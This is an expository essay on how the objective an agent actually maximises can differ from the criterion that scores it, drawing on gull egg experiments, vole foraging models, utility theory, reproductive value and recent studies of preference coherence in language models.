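# The objective an agent maximises and the objective it should maximise

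## The function an agent maximises and the function that scores it

The behaviour of an animal, person or machine may consistently maximise one quantity while its environment, employer or designer scores the results by another. Biologists and economists studied the gap between the two long before anyone applied the idea to trained AI systems. For example, McNamara, Houston and Collins note in *Optimality Models in Behavioural Biology* that a bird choosing which eggs to sit on relies on simple rules and tends to favour the biggest egg. This preference probably helps a bird in a wild nest, but when an experimenter puts out something much bigger, the same preference can lead the bird to try to incubate an object too large to be an egg.

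Tinbergen (1948), in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, reported that gulls and many other ground-nesting birds will try to incubate objects of widely varying size and colour, provided they are rounded. Tinbergen, a founder of ethology (the biological study of animal behaviour), explained this by arguing that an innate response depends on a few features of a situation, which he called sign stimuli, and that the animal ignores the rest even when its senses register them. Different features of the same object can trigger separate responses. In one test, a herring gull given a wooden egg of normal size and shape but intense red repeatedly began to sit because of the shape, then pecked at the egg because of the colour. If the gull managed to settle, the feel of the egg brought it to rest, and none of these responses required it to estimate whether the object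 held a chick.

Gerard Baerends, a pupil of Tinbergen, pursued the question in the 1950s and 1960s. The University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs* describes how Baerends and his students swapped real eggs for fakes in a gull colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling. He had decorated about two hundred dummies with different patterns, and he also made glass, square and giant eggs. The gulls cared little about spots or colour. None of them would retrieve a flat egg from beside the nest, but they made every effort to retrieve a big dummy with rounded corners. This short popular account gives no counts, but a long research programme lies behind it. Ruwet (1999), in *L’univers du goéland argenté (Larus argentatus)*, records twelve breeding seasons between 1951 and 1974 in which Baerends, Drent and their group offered herring gulls pairs of artificial eggs. Tinbergen had warned that such choice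 tests can mislead, since an animal often responds to whichever dummy it sees first, but Ruwet considered the Groningen procedures strict.

A gull's rule for choosing eggs and the rule's effect on its offspring need separate descriptions. Suppose a gull is choosing between a small egg, a large egg and a wooden dummy twice the size of either. Ranked by size, the order is dummy, large egg, small egg. Ranked by the number of chicks each is likely to yield, the dummy comes last, and the large egg still beats the small one if size is a fair guide to quality. In a nest without dummies the two rankings agree, so an observer who watched only such nests could not tell which one the bird was following.

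A similar separation applies to behaviour that works well. McNamara and colleagues take the case of a vole that avoids foraging in the open when a hawk is overhead. The mechanistic explanation is that the vole is frightened. The functional explanation is that voles that avoid hawks are more likely to survive and breed than voles that ignore them. Fear drives the living vole's behaviour, but the link between fear and breeding success lies in the history of its ancestors.

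### The terms and their uses

Natural selection makes heritable traits more common when they lead to more surviving offspring. It requires that individuals differ in a trait, that offspring tend to inherit it, and that it affects how many offspring survive. To explain present behaviour this way, McNamara and colleagues also assume that the ancestors of today's animals lived in a similar environment. When all these conditions hold, individuals with high fitness tend to dominate the population, although in some genetic systems selection lowers the population's average fitness.

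In *The point of view of a zoologist*, David McFarland extends the same idea beyond living things. His "principle of optimal design" is that any system that can be modified in successive versions will tend to evolve towards the best configuration for the selective pressures, or market forces, acting on those versions.

Fitness measures how well a heritable trait or strategy spreads. In simple cases it is the expected number of surviving offspring over a lifetime. A related measure, reproductive value, is the number of future offspring expected of an animal in its present state. The lifetime count is sometimes too crude, because offspring can differ in condition and early offspring can start breeding sooner than late ones.

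Utility is a number assigned to each possible outcome so that an agent with consistent preferences always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. *Utility and rational decision-making* (Wahde, 2007) gives the example of someone who is indifferent between a certain $30 and an even chance of $100 or nothing. If nothing has a utility of 0 and $100 has a utility of 1, then $30 must have a utility of 0.5. The gamble pays $50 on average, so this person would give up as much as $20 on average to avoid the risk. The scale is arbitrary, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the preferences unchanged.

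This definition doesn't require the preferences to be good for the agent. Wahde counts an agent as rational if it tries to maximise utility, but adds that it behaves intelligently only if evolution or learning has shaped its utility function appropriately. A gull that always chooses to sit on the largest rounded object is consistent, and in that narrow sense rational, even when the object is a piece of wood and not an egg.

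An operative objective is the quantity that an agent's behaviour actually maximises, whether or not the agent represents it. Even very simple organisms can behave as if they were comparing options. *Stentor*, a single-celled animal without a nervous system, attaches itself to a rock or similar object and sweeps food into its mouth with hair-like cilia. When a noxious substance arrives, it can turn away, reverse its cilia, contract and wait, or break loose, in increasing order of energy spent. Wahde describes a model, based on work by Staddon, in which each of these four responses has a number that rises with the irritation and decays over time. Feeding has a constant number, and the model animal always does whatever has the highest number. With suitable constants, the model matches the behaviour of *Stentor* quite accurately, including its habit of sometimes skipping a step in the sequence.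 The cell itself need not contain anything like these numbers.

An external criterion is a function that scores an agent's behaviour from outside, such as fitness, an employer's profit or a planner's measure of public welfare. Evolutionary robotics offers an unusually clear case because the experimenters write the criterion down. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) discusses experiments in which each robot has an artificial genome that describes the connections of a small neural network. The first robots have random genes and behave randomly. The experimenters score them, for example by how fast and straight they move or how often they hit obstacles, and use the scores to select among the genomes. The network turns sensor readings into movement, and can do so without containing the formula for the score.

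The examples below set the terms side by side. Outside biology, "selection" and "fitness" are analogies.

| Term | Biology | Economics | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Voles that hide from hawks leave more young, and hiding spreads | Buyers desert the worse versions of a product, and makers copy the better ones | Experimenters copy the genomes of high-scoring robots |
| Fitness | A vole's expected number of surviving young | The rate at which a product design gains buyers | A robot's score for fast, straight driving without collisions |
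| Utility | The number that a model of *Stentor* attaches to contracting | 0.5 for a certain $30, on the scale used above | The number that a delivery robot's program attaches to recharging |
| Operative objective | The size of the egg under the bird | The commission that a salesperson earns | Distance from dark patches, for a robot that steers by them |
| External criterion | The number of chicks that survive | The employer's profit | The number of collisions |

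### McFarland's cost function and goal function

In ethology, McFarland called the two functions the cost function and the objective function, or goal function. In his account, the cost function belongs to the environment. It specifies how much each of an animal's possible states and actions actually reduces its fitness, for example through the risk of starvation at a given level of reserves or the risk from predators while it feeds in the open. The goal function belongs to the animal and describes what its behaviour actually minimises or maximises. Ethologists commonly work with cost and economists with utility, but a benefit is a negative cost, as Wahde notes. McFarland's cost function is therefore an external criterion with its sign reversed, and his goal function is an operative objective.

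In McFarland's view, the two functions would coincide only in a perfectly adapted animal, which would weigh every danger and benefit according to its real effect on fitness. A weaker match is enough to predict choices, since the goal function only has to rank the available options correctly. The gull's preference for larger eggs may do this for every egg that a gull ever lays and still fail for a dummy egg. A claim that an animal has the right goals therefore always applies to some range of circumstances.

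McFarland places the cost function in the environment, which fits what Lewontin (1978), in *Adaptation*, called the modern view of adaptation: the external world sets certain problems that organisms need to solve, and natural selection creates the solutions. Placing the function entirely in the environment is a little too simple, because it depends on the animal's body as well as its surroundings. A frosty night, for instance, is more dangerous for a small bird than for a goose. The function is external in the sense that the animal cannot change it by having other preferences. A gull's eagerness to sit on a wooden egg doesn't make the egg more likely to hatch.

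In *Intelligent Behavior in Animals and Robots*, McFarland and Bösser (1993) extended the approach to machines. They proposed assessing a robot's behaviour by its consequences for the robot's intended role.

### Quadratic costs and the order of activities

A cost function yields predictions only once it has a definite shape. In *On the Fitness of Behavior Sequences* (1976), Richard Sibly and McFarland proposed a quadratic one, in which cost grows with the square of a deficit, and used it to predict sequences of behaviour. If hunger is measured in units of missing food, a deficit of 2 units has a cost of 2² = 4, and a deficit of 10 units has a cost of 10² = 100. One unit of food therefore reduces the cost by 19 for an animal that is 10 units short (100 − 81), but by only 3 for an animal that is 2 units short (4 − 1).

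There is a biological reason to expect some curve of this kind. An animal's internal state has lethal limits, and a small further loss matters much more near a limit than far from it.

The consequences for behaviour appear when an animal has two needs and can attend to only one at a time. Let its food deficit be *h* and its water deficit *w*, with a total cost of

*C* = *h*² + *w*².

If eating removes *a* units of food deficit per minute and drinking removes *b* units of water deficit per minute, eating reduces the cost at a rate of 2*ah* and drinking at a rate of 2*bw*. The animal does best to eat while *ah* is larger than *bw*, to drink while *bw* is larger, and to divide its time once they are equal.

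Suppose that the food deficit *h* is 10 and the water deficit *w* is 2, and that the animal can eat 1 unit a minute or drink 2. It should eat first, because rate times deficit is larger for food (1 × 10) than for water (2 × 2). After six minutes the food deficit is down to 4 and the two products are equal. The animal should then spend about four fifths of its time eating and the rest drinking, so that both deficits reach zero together after five more minutes. With the cost *C* = *h* + *w* instead, the animal should drink first however hungry it is, because drinking removes more units per minute.

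This simplified example assumes that the deficits do not grow in the meantime and that switching between activities carries no penalty, although in nature it often does. It also adds hunger and thirst as though neither affected the other. A quadratic curve stays finite at the point of death, so near death, where the danger is greatest, it can only approximate the real danger.

Such a calculation predicts the behaviour of an animal whose goal function matches the assumed cost function. If a real animal drinks first, the observer may have the wrong cost function or the wrong feeding rates, or may have both right while the animal minimises something else. To tell which is true, the observer would need to measure the risks independently, because the sequence alone does not settle it.

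### The planner's function in economics

Economists use a similar pair of functions to study public policy. Each person chooses what maximises their own utility. A policy-maker judges the outcome by another function, usually called a social welfare function, which combines the effects on everybody.

Suppose that a driver on a congested road values a trip at $10, that fuel and time cost the driver $6, and that the extra car delays other people by an amount worth $7 to them. The driver gains $4 by going, so the driver goes. A planner who measures welfare as the sum of these gains and losses counts 10 − 6 − 7 = −3 and would prefer the car to stay at home. A toll of $7 turns the driver's gain into a loss of $3. The driver still cares only about private gains and losses, but the driver's function and the planner's now rank driving and staying at home in the same order.

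The comparison with biology is limited. A planner has aims, can be wrong about what serves the public, and can change the toll next year, whereas no one pursues fitness on the gulls' behalf. Fitness "scores" a gull's behaviour only in the sense that gulls with some inherited rules leave more descendants than gulls with others.

A policy-maker's function, which assigns values to outcomes, is easily confused with a "policy function", which in economics and machine learning usually means a rule that gives an action for each state. McNamara and colleagues call such a rule a strategy and write it as π(*x*, *t*), the action that an organism takes in state *x* at time *t*. A vole that leaves cover for food only when its energy reserves have fallen below a certain level is following a policy function in this sense. The rule specifies when the vole will come out but not what it gains by doing so,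 and more than one objective could produce the same rule.

### Three causes of divergence

Selection tends to bring operative objectives closer to fitness. McNamara and colleagues report that simple optimisation models often predict behaviour reasonably well when biologists observe animals in the environment in which the behaviour evolved. They do not expect exact optimality even there, because animals act on rules of thumb. Three causes in particular keep the operative objective and the external criterion apart:

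- **Evolutionary lag:** when an environment changes, a population goes on for some generations with inherited rules that suited the old one.
- **Individual variation:** mutation and the reshuffling of genes keep producing individuals with different rules, and they cannot all have the best one.
- **Competition:** the fitness of one animal's behaviour depends on what other animals do, so a rule that succeeds against one set of rivals may fail against another.

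## When it is true to say that an agent maximises something

Saying that a gull maximises the size of the egg under it can mean several things. It may mean only that the gull consistently takes the largest of whatever eggs an experimenter puts out, so a function of size fits its behaviour. It may mean that something inside the gull compares the eggs on a common scale and selects the one with the highest value. Or it may mean that the gull represents a goal, such as a nest with the largest egg in it, and acts to reach it. Each of these claims needs different evidence. For example, a marble in a bowl always comes to rest at the lowest point, so a function of height fits its behaviour perfectly, but nothing in the marble compares heights.

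An observer who chooses the function after seeing an agent's behaviour can easily find one that the agent maximised. If a function assigns 1 to everything an animal did yesterday and 0 to everything it might have done instead, then the animal maximised that function. The claim that an agent maximises a function is informative only when the function is simple enough to predict choices that the observer has not yet seen.

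Economists have worked out exactly what a set of choices must be like for a utility function to fit it. *Utility and rational decision-making* lists four conditions, which go back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

- **Ordering:** the agent can rank any two outcomes and sticks to the ranking.
- **Transitivity:** an agent that prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z* also prefers *x* to *z*.
- **The Archimedean condition:** no outcome is so good or so bad that a small enough probability cannot offset it.
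- **Independence:** mixing two outcomes with the same chance of a third does not change which of them the agent prefers.

An agent that meets all four conditions acts as though it were maximising expected utility. None of the conditions is trivial. For example, the Archimedean condition implies that a person who prefers $2 to $1, and $1 to death, would accept some tiny risk of death for the extra dollar. This sounds absurd, but Wahde points out that people risk their lives every day by driving to save time.

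All four conditions concern an agent's choices and do not specify what produces them. According to *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (2023), economists treat utility maximisation as a mathematical tool and do not take it literally. In the terms used here, they claim only that an agent's choices are consistent.

### Three meanings of rationality

Alex Kacelnik, a biologist who studies animal choice, sorted uses of "rational" by discipline in *Meanings of Rationality* (2006). Philosophers and psychologists usually call a belief or an action rational when the agent reached it by reasoning. Economists call choices rational when they are consistent, whatever the agent wants. Biologists call behaviour rational when it maximises fitness in the circumstances in which it evolved.

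Berg and Gigerenzer (2006), in *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?*, credit Kacelnik, Schuck-Paim and Pompilio with showing that meeting the economist's standard, the consistency axioms, is neither necessary nor sufficient for meeting the biologist's, adaptive behaviour. It is not sufficient because an animal can consistently make choices that are not adaptive, like a gull that sits on a wooden egg.

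In 2014, McNamara, Trimmer and Houston gave one explanation of how an animal could choose inconsistently because it maximises fitness. The University of Bristol illustrates it with a small property developer who renovates one house at a time. Suppose that house A earns $20,000 in two months, house B earns $45,000 in six, and no other work will turn up in that time. The developer should buy B. Now suppose there is also option C, a supply of repair jobs that pay $8,000 a month. Buying A leaves four months for C and brings in $20,000 + $32,000 = $52,000, so A is now better than B. Adding C reverses the developer's preference between A and B, even though the developer wants the most money in both cases.

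Foraging animals face the same problem, because foods differ in handling time. An animal may do best to prefer oranges to bananas and bananas to apples, but this doesn't determine whether it does best to prefer oranges to apples.

*Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* (Houston, McNamara and Steer, 2007) reaches the same result in a different way. An option that an animal does not currently choose can still protect it against a run of bad luck later. For instance, a bird might safely gamble on a rich but unreliable feeder if a poorer, dependable one is nearby, but the same gamble could kill it if the dependable feeder were not there.

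Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik argue in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (2004) that an option's value depends on both its properties and the animal's state. An experimenter who compares a hungry animal's choices with a fed one's may therefore find them inconsistent even though the objective has not changed.

Houston, McNamara and Steer, in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?* (2011), expect selection to produce rules that perform well, but good rules can still lead to bad decisions. Several rules may do about equally well in the environment where they evolved and very differently in a laboratory. Their example is the matching law, under which an animal divides its effort between two sources of food in proportion to what each has yielded. Researchers have long debated whether animals do this instead of maximising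 their total gain. When an animal seems to decide badly, it is also possible that the animal is right and the biologist is wrong about what is optimal, because the experiment is too simple and leaves out something that matters in nature.

Consistent choices sometimes also increase fitness. Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues found in *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive* (2017) that male flies rank females from different inbred lines transitively, and that these choices help the males produce more offspring.

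Results for the nematode worm *C. elegans* are mixed. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects within single sensory neurons* (2019) reports that about twice as many worms went to one odour as to another when the third choice was a neutral liquid. When a third odour replaced the liquid, the preference reversed, again by about two to one, although only about 10% of the worms chose the new odour. But *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods as if maximizing economic utility* (2023) gives evidence that the same species passes a stricter test than pairwise transitivity, which also accounts for how much of each food is on offer. A maximiser must prefer more of a good thing to less, and pairwise tests cannot show whether an animal does. A worm may therefore count as a maximiser for one set of options and not for another.

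### Inferring the objective from behaviour

The calculation of eating and drinking in the previous section started from an assumed cost function and derived the behaviour. McFarland and Houston called the opposite procedure the "inverse optimality approach". The observer assumes that the animal maximises something and tries to work out from its behaviour what that is.

*A state-free optimization model for sequences of behaviour* (Grafen, 2002) applied this approach to animal welfare. Researchers in that field want to know how much a captive animal values an activity such as play, without having to explain how it helps the animal breed. Fitness is also a poor guide on a farm, because the farmer controls or prevents reproduction. Grafen accepts that selection made animals efficient optimisers in their ancestors' environment, but in artificial surroundings the quantity they optimise may bear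 little resemblance to fitness.

He started from an experiment in which Cooper and Mason gave farmed mink access to several activity areas and varied the weight of the doors leading to them. They analysed the results with the economist's model of a consumer, who buys quantities *x* and *y* of two goods at prices *p* and *q* and maximises a utility *u*(*x*, *y*) while keeping *px* + *qy* within a budget *b*. If a heavy door is like a high price, the mink's willingness to push it should show how much the mink values what lies behind it.

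Grafen found that the analogy between a mink and a shopper fits loosely. A door works like an entry fee: half an hour of feeding takes one push if the mink stays, but three if it comes and goes in ten-minute visits. Counting visits instead of minutes helps with the price, but the utility function then ignores how long each visit lasts. A mink also has no fixed budget of pushes, whereas a shopper has a fixed amount of money. Finally, the experiment does not show whether the price is the weight of the door, its square root or its logarithm.

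His alternative describes a repeating sequence of activities. Each activity *a* brings a benefit *f*ₐ(*t*) when the animal performs it for a time *t*, and a benefit *g*ₐ(*t*), often negative, when the animal goes without it for a time *t*. Feeding, for example, has a positive *f* and a negative *g*, because the stomach empties between meals. Adding up the benefits over the whole sequence and dividing by its length gives a benefit rate *b*ₐ for each activity. The animal then chooses the sequence with the highest

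*r* = *u*(*b*₁, *b*₂, …, *b*ₙ).

The model is "state-free" because it contains no variable for hunger or any other internal condition. An observer can roughly measure hunger by how much an animal eats when food is unlimited, but no one knows how to measure a shortage of play. Leaving out states keeps the model from favouring activities that are easy to measure. In his worked example, Grafen chose the functions himself and derived the behaviour from them, but he left the harder step of recovering the functions from real data for later.

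It is hard to identify what an agent maximises because many functions can fit the same choices. Some differ only in the scale of utility, which doesn't change the objective. The problem is more serious when two quantities rise and fall together across every option the animal has met. Suppose a bird can eat a red fruit or a green one, and an experimenter later injects the green fruit with a sweetener that contains no energy.

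| | Red fruit | Green fruit | Choice if the bird maximises sweetness | Choice if the bird maximises energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the injection | Sweetness 8, energy 40 | Sweetness 5, energy 25 | Red | Red |
| After the injection | Sweetness 8, energy 40 | Sweetness 10, energy 25 | Green | Red |

Even a thousand choices before the injection would not show which of the two objectives the bird maximises. If the bird does not make mistakes, one choice after the injection would rule out one of them. But if it takes the red fruit, the observer still doesn't know that it maximises energy, because it may simply like red.

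Biologists have used real experiments of this kind. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) gives the example of freshwater plankton, which change their depth over the course of the day. The philosopher Larry Wright argued in 1973 that the goal of this movement is to keep the light around them roughly constant, because artificial lamps can change the movement. He said its function is to secure a steady supply of oxygen. Okasha thinks the benefit is more likely to be escape from predators, but agrees that the plankton respond to light and that selection favoured the response because of something else that varies with light.

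### A single cell and a simple robot

The single-celled *Stentor* is a useful test case. In the model that reproduces its avoidance responses, the utility *U* of each response changes according to

d*U*/d*t* = *bX* − *aU*,

where *X* is the concentration of the noxious substance and *a* and *b* are constants that differ from one response to another. In a steady irritation, *U* levels off at *bX*/*a*. A response with a large *b* therefore gets ahead early, and a response with a large ratio of *b* to *a* wins in the end. Suitable constants make the model cell turn away first and break loose last. In Wahde's simulation the irritant then fades slowly, and at the next disturbance the cell skips the milder responses and breaks loose at once.

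The fit is less impressive than it looks, because the four avoidance responses and feeding have nine adjustable constants between them. It also supports less than the word "utility" suggests. Each *U* measures how strongly recent irritation drives a response, not what the response would achieve, and nothing in the equations represents a goal such as clean water. The model compares its responses on a common scale, but the living cell may not, because a set of thresholds, with contraction at one level of irritation and detachment at a higher one, could produce much the same sequence.

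Scott Alexander's essay *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011) imagines an even simpler machine. The robot rolls forward, scans the scene with a camera and fires a laser at any area whose blue value passes a threshold. An onlooker would naturally conclude that it wants to rid the world of blue things. But when a grey projector casts a blue hologram, the robot ignores the projector and keeps shooting at the hologram, to no effect. If someone fits a lens that inverts colours, the robot doesn't try to prevent or correct for this, and starts shooting at yellow objects.

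In Alexander's view, the robot executes a behaviour and maximises nothing. The goal of removing blue objects belonged to whoever built it. One could still describe the robot as maximising a more complicated objective, with exceptions for holograms and lenses, but Alexander rejects this as overfitting, like drawing a curve through every stray point on a graph.

A robot that fires at holograms may still be pursuing a goal. In a comment on the essay, Wei Dai imagines a second robot that behaves the same way but models the world as a grid of coloured cells, predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change colour, and assigns negative utility to blue cells. This robot compares outcomes and represents a goal, but it fires at holograms as the first robot does because its model of the world does not include them. To tell the two apart, an observer would have to look inside them or find out whether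 better information about the effects of a shot changes what they do. Alexander's robot would go on firing even if a separate module taught it everything about projectors.

### Executing adaptations and pursuing goals

John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, took a similar view of living things in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), as did the anthropologist Donald Symons. On this view, organisms execute adaptations, which are the traits and rules that selection has built into them, rather than pursuing fitness.

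Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, restated the view that organisms execute adaptations rather than maximise fitness in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*. A Phillips screwdriver does not reshape itself when it meets a slotted screw, because its purpose was in its designer's mind, not in the tool. Humans likewise have a taste for sugar and fat because people who liked scarce, energy-rich food left more descendants. The taste now works through a sensor in the tongue connected to circuits that make a person want similar food again. No part of this mechanism tracks descendants, so it works the same way on chocolate.

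Yudkowsky adds that no one who set out to maximise the spread of their genes would eat a cookie unless they were starving. This exaggerates the harm in a cookie, but his argument does not depend on the exaggeration. He also rejects the weaker claim that people now do whatever would have spread their genes in a hunter-gatherer society. Hunter-gatherers had no chocolate, and no one who eats it is working out what would have been best for their ancestors.

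People can still have goals. Someone who wants chocolate, finds the shop shut and walks to another represents an outcome and acts to bring it about. The taste for sweet things is an adaptation, and executing it can involve a good deal of planning. The slogan means only that fitness isn't the goal of the plan.

Okasha distinguishes three settings in which biologists make statements about goals, and asks whether the statements in each are literally true, the result of human bias or a useful fiction.

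In the mid-twentieth century, philosophers and biologists tried to define goal-directed behaviour without mentioning minds. Ernest Nagel counted a system as goal-directed if it can reach the same end by different routes and keeps to it despite disturbances, as the human body does in holding the water content of the blood at about 90%. He wanted his definition to exclude the marble in the bowl. Ernst Mayr instead required an evolved program, chiefly in the genes, that encodes the endpoint. Nagel objected that no one can see such a program, so people must judge by behaviour. Okasha replies that this confuses how we recognise a goal-directed process with what makes it one. He also questions both men's assumption that goal-directedness is an objective property that only needs to be defined. Biologists do not use "goal-directed" as a technical term.

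Researchers who study animal minds use a narrower condition, under which behaviour is goal-directed if it results from a mental representation of the goal. A statement about an animal's goal is then literally true or false depending on what goes on in the animal's head.

Evolutionary biologists often speak more loosely. They may say that female rats kill malformed offspring because the mothers know the young will die and don't want to waste resources on them. Selection could favour the killing whether or not the mothers know this, so the explanation can be a good guide to why the behaviour evolved even if it is false about what the rats know and want.

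### The dispute over language models

Researchers now apply the same tests to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot. They repeated the questions with the options in both orders and fitted a utility to each outcome. Their method allows for inconsistent answers by giving each outcome *x* an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ². The probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is then

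*P* = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, for example, the model should choose the better outcome about 84% of the time.

This function fitted larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. The utilities could also be predicted from the models' internal activity. This bears on the claim of comparison, though a model need not use the utilities to choose just because they can be predicted in this way. When the models answered open questions, the largest named their highest-utility option just over 60% of the time.

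Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that fitting a function to a fixed set of choices is too easy. They wrote seven versions of 100 of the same outcomes, ranging from least to most desirable, and had models choose between each version and 30 unrelated statements. A coherent model should choose a better version of an outcome at least as often as a worse one. On average, only 59.5% of the seven-version series met this condition, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on, reached 80.1%. Yet the models could tell which versions were better, since they picked the better one 97.3% of the time when they compared two versions of the same outcome directly.

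The test is strict because one small dip fails a whole series, and most series did rise overall. Part of the disagreement is about how much noise a coherent agent may show. The two teams also disagree about whether coherence grows with scale. Ajayi and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 did worse than its smaller version, GPT-5.4-Mini, with or without reasoning, although reasoning helped both. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) supports the earlier result. It had 20 models carry out the tasks the models chose, and found that their preferences became stronger and more coherent as capability rose.

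Some utility function is easy to find for a language model because of how the model produces an answer. When it replies with a single token (a word or part of a word), it gives every possible token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that this rule is identical to a standard economic model of choice, with the scores as utilities. Utilities therefore exist by construction for any one question. Researchers still need to test whether they stay the same when the options are reordered or the other options change, and the study found limits to this stability.

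Wording can matter even more. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) tested 82 models on two logically equivalent versions of a voting problem that set individual interests against group interests. The models chose a particular option 4.3% of the time in one version and 68.8% of the time in the other.

A utility fitted to a model's answers may also fail to predict how well the model works for the outcomes it ranks highly. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes a direct test that keeps the writing task the same and changes only the promised consequence of success, from one the model ranks high to one it ranks low. Judges score the work without knowing which consequence the model was offered. The study reports a gap between the utilities and the behaviour. It also discusses earlier work with similar results, in which a model's measured preferences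 matched its advice on donations and its refusals but had mixed or no effects on how well it performed a task.

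## Fitness as the standard for what an animal should maximise

To judge whether an animal has the right objective, a biologist needs to score its actions by their effect on fitness. Most actions affect fitness only indirectly. Eating a seed or hiding from a hawk doesn't immediately give a vole more offspring, but it improves the vole's chances of having them later.

### Reproductive value

McNamara and colleagues measure an animal's prospects by its reproductive value. In the simplest case this is *V*(*x*, *t*), the expected number of surviving offspring that an animal in state *x* produces from time *t* onwards. The state can include anything that affects the animal's future, such as its energy reserves, its immune system, the size of its territory or the number of young in its nest. A dead animal has a reproductive value of zero.

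Suppose the animal takes an action *u* between time *t* and time *t* + 1. Its expected number of future offspring is then

*H*(*x*, *t*; *u*) = *B*(*x*, *t*; *u*) + E[*V*(*X*, *t* + 1)],

where *B* is the expected number of offspring that it produces in the interval and that survive to the end of it, *X* is the state in which the animal ends up, and E is an average over the possible states. The best action is the one with the highest *H*, so

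*V*(*x*, *t*) = the maximum of *H*(*x*, *t*; *u*) over all available actions *u*.

These are dynamic programming equations, which define the value of a state now in terms of the values of states one step later. The calculation therefore starts at the end of the period and works backwards.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small bird needs more than 5 units of energy at dusk to survive the night, and that surviving is worth 4 future offspring. The bird uses 1 unit an hour. A foraging trip takes an hour and brings in 4 units, but on each trip the bird has a one in five chance of being killed by a predator. With 2 units left an hour before dusk, the bird will die whatever it does, because even a successful trip leaves it with only 5 units, so its reproductive value is 0. With 2 units left two hours before dusk, it has time for two trips, and its reproductive value is 0.8 × 0.8 × 4 = 2.56.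 With 7 units left an hour before dusk, it will survive without foraging, so its reproductive value is 4. The value of the same amount of food therefore depends on the bird's energy reserves and the time left before dusk, and can be zero.

### When a vole should leave cover

McNamara and colleagues use the same equations to work out when a vole should come into the open for food. A vole with reserves *x* that stays under cover has reserves of *x* − 1 one step later. If it goes out for an item containing *e* units of energy, a predator kills it with probability *z*, and otherwise it ends up with *x* + *e* − 1. It produces no offspring during the interval in either case. Let *V*₀ stand for *V*(*x* − 1, *t* + 1), the vole's reproductive value after staying, and *V*₁ for *V*(*x* + *e* − 1, *t* + 1), its value after a safe trip. Staying is worth *V*₀ and leaving is worth (1 − *z*)*V*₁, so the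 vole should leave if

*V*₁ − *V*₀ > *zV*₁.

The left side is the value of the food, measured in offspring. The right side is the probability of death multiplied by the number of future offspring the vole would lose by dying.

The following numbers are invented, with a risk of death of 0.2 for each trip.

| | Low reserves | High reserves |
|---|---|---|
| Value of staying | 2.5 | 4.7 |
| Value after a safe trip | 4.0 | 5.0 |
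| Expected value of leaving | 0.8 × 4.0 = 3.2 | 0.8 × 5.0 = 4.0 |
| Value of the food | 4.0 − 2.5 = 1.5 | 5.0 − 4.7 = 0.3 |
| Cost of the danger | 0.2 × 4.0 = 0.8 | 0.2 × 5.0 = 1.0 |
| Better action | Leave | Stay |

A well-fed vole gains less from food than a hungry one and loses more reproductive value if it is killed. Reproductive value often rises with reserves, but more and more slowly. In that case, the vole should go out when its reserves are below a critical level and stay in when they are above it. This level falls as the danger increases.

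A vole that maximises food goes out in both cases. This is the right choice when its reserves are low, but when they are high it gets 4.0 expected offspring instead of the 4.7 it would get by staying in, a loss of 0.7. This difference in value between the best action and the chosen one measures how much worse the vole does because it has the wrong objective. A vole that maximises safety stays in when its reserves are low and gets 2.5 expected offspring instead of 3.2, which is also a loss of 0.7. In this example, which of the two objectives is worse depends on how often the vole's reserves are low.

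Such losses add up over a lifetime, each weighted by the chance that the vole lives long enough to make the mistake. An objective other than fitness may therefore reduce the vole's fitness very little if it leads to the wrong choice only in rare situations, or only between options of nearly equal value.

Many models of foraging replace reproductive value with something easier to measure, usually the average rate at which an animal gains energy. In these models, an animal should take a prey item only if its energy divided by its handling time exceeds the best average rate the animal can achieve in its surroundings. For example, a bird that can average 2 units a minute should ignore a beetle that yields 6 units but takes 4 minutes to open. Gyllenberg, Metz and Service (2011), in *When do optimisation arguments make evolutionary sense?*, warn that energy intake stands in for fitness only under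 additional assumptions. Eating faster may do an animal little good if it also greatly increases its exposure to predators.

Pierce and Ollason (1987), in *Eight Reasons Why Optimal Foraging Theory Is a Complete Waste of Time*, drew a harsher conclusion from the same problem. If an animal must watch for predators while it feeds, feeding is not an independent activity, and there is no reason to expect selection to maximise performance in it. They argued that biologists have no objective way to divide behaviour into independent activities and so can assume only that selection maximises reproductive output. Reproductive value answers part of this objection by putting food and safety on a single scale, without requiring the animal to maximise either. But the modeller must still decide which states and actions to include, and a poor choice will produce the wrong standard.

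### Counting descendants

A count of offspring over a lifetime doesn't account for how early they are born. Suppose an asexual animal comes in two types. The first has 2 surviving offspring after one year and then dies, and the second has 3 after two years and then dies. The second type has more offspring, but after two years an individual of the first type has 4 living descendants and one of the second type has only 3.

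McNamara and colleagues deal with this by counting descendants. They imagine a yearly census and ask how many descendants an individual in each state will have in each state a year later, counting the individual itself if it survives. If these numbers stay the same from year to year, the type eventually grows by a constant factor λ each year, and λ is its fitness. (λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these numbers.) In the example, λ is 2 for the first type and √3, or about 1.73, for the second. Reproductive value then becomes the number of descendants that an animal in a given state leaves in the distant future, relative to an animal in a reference state.

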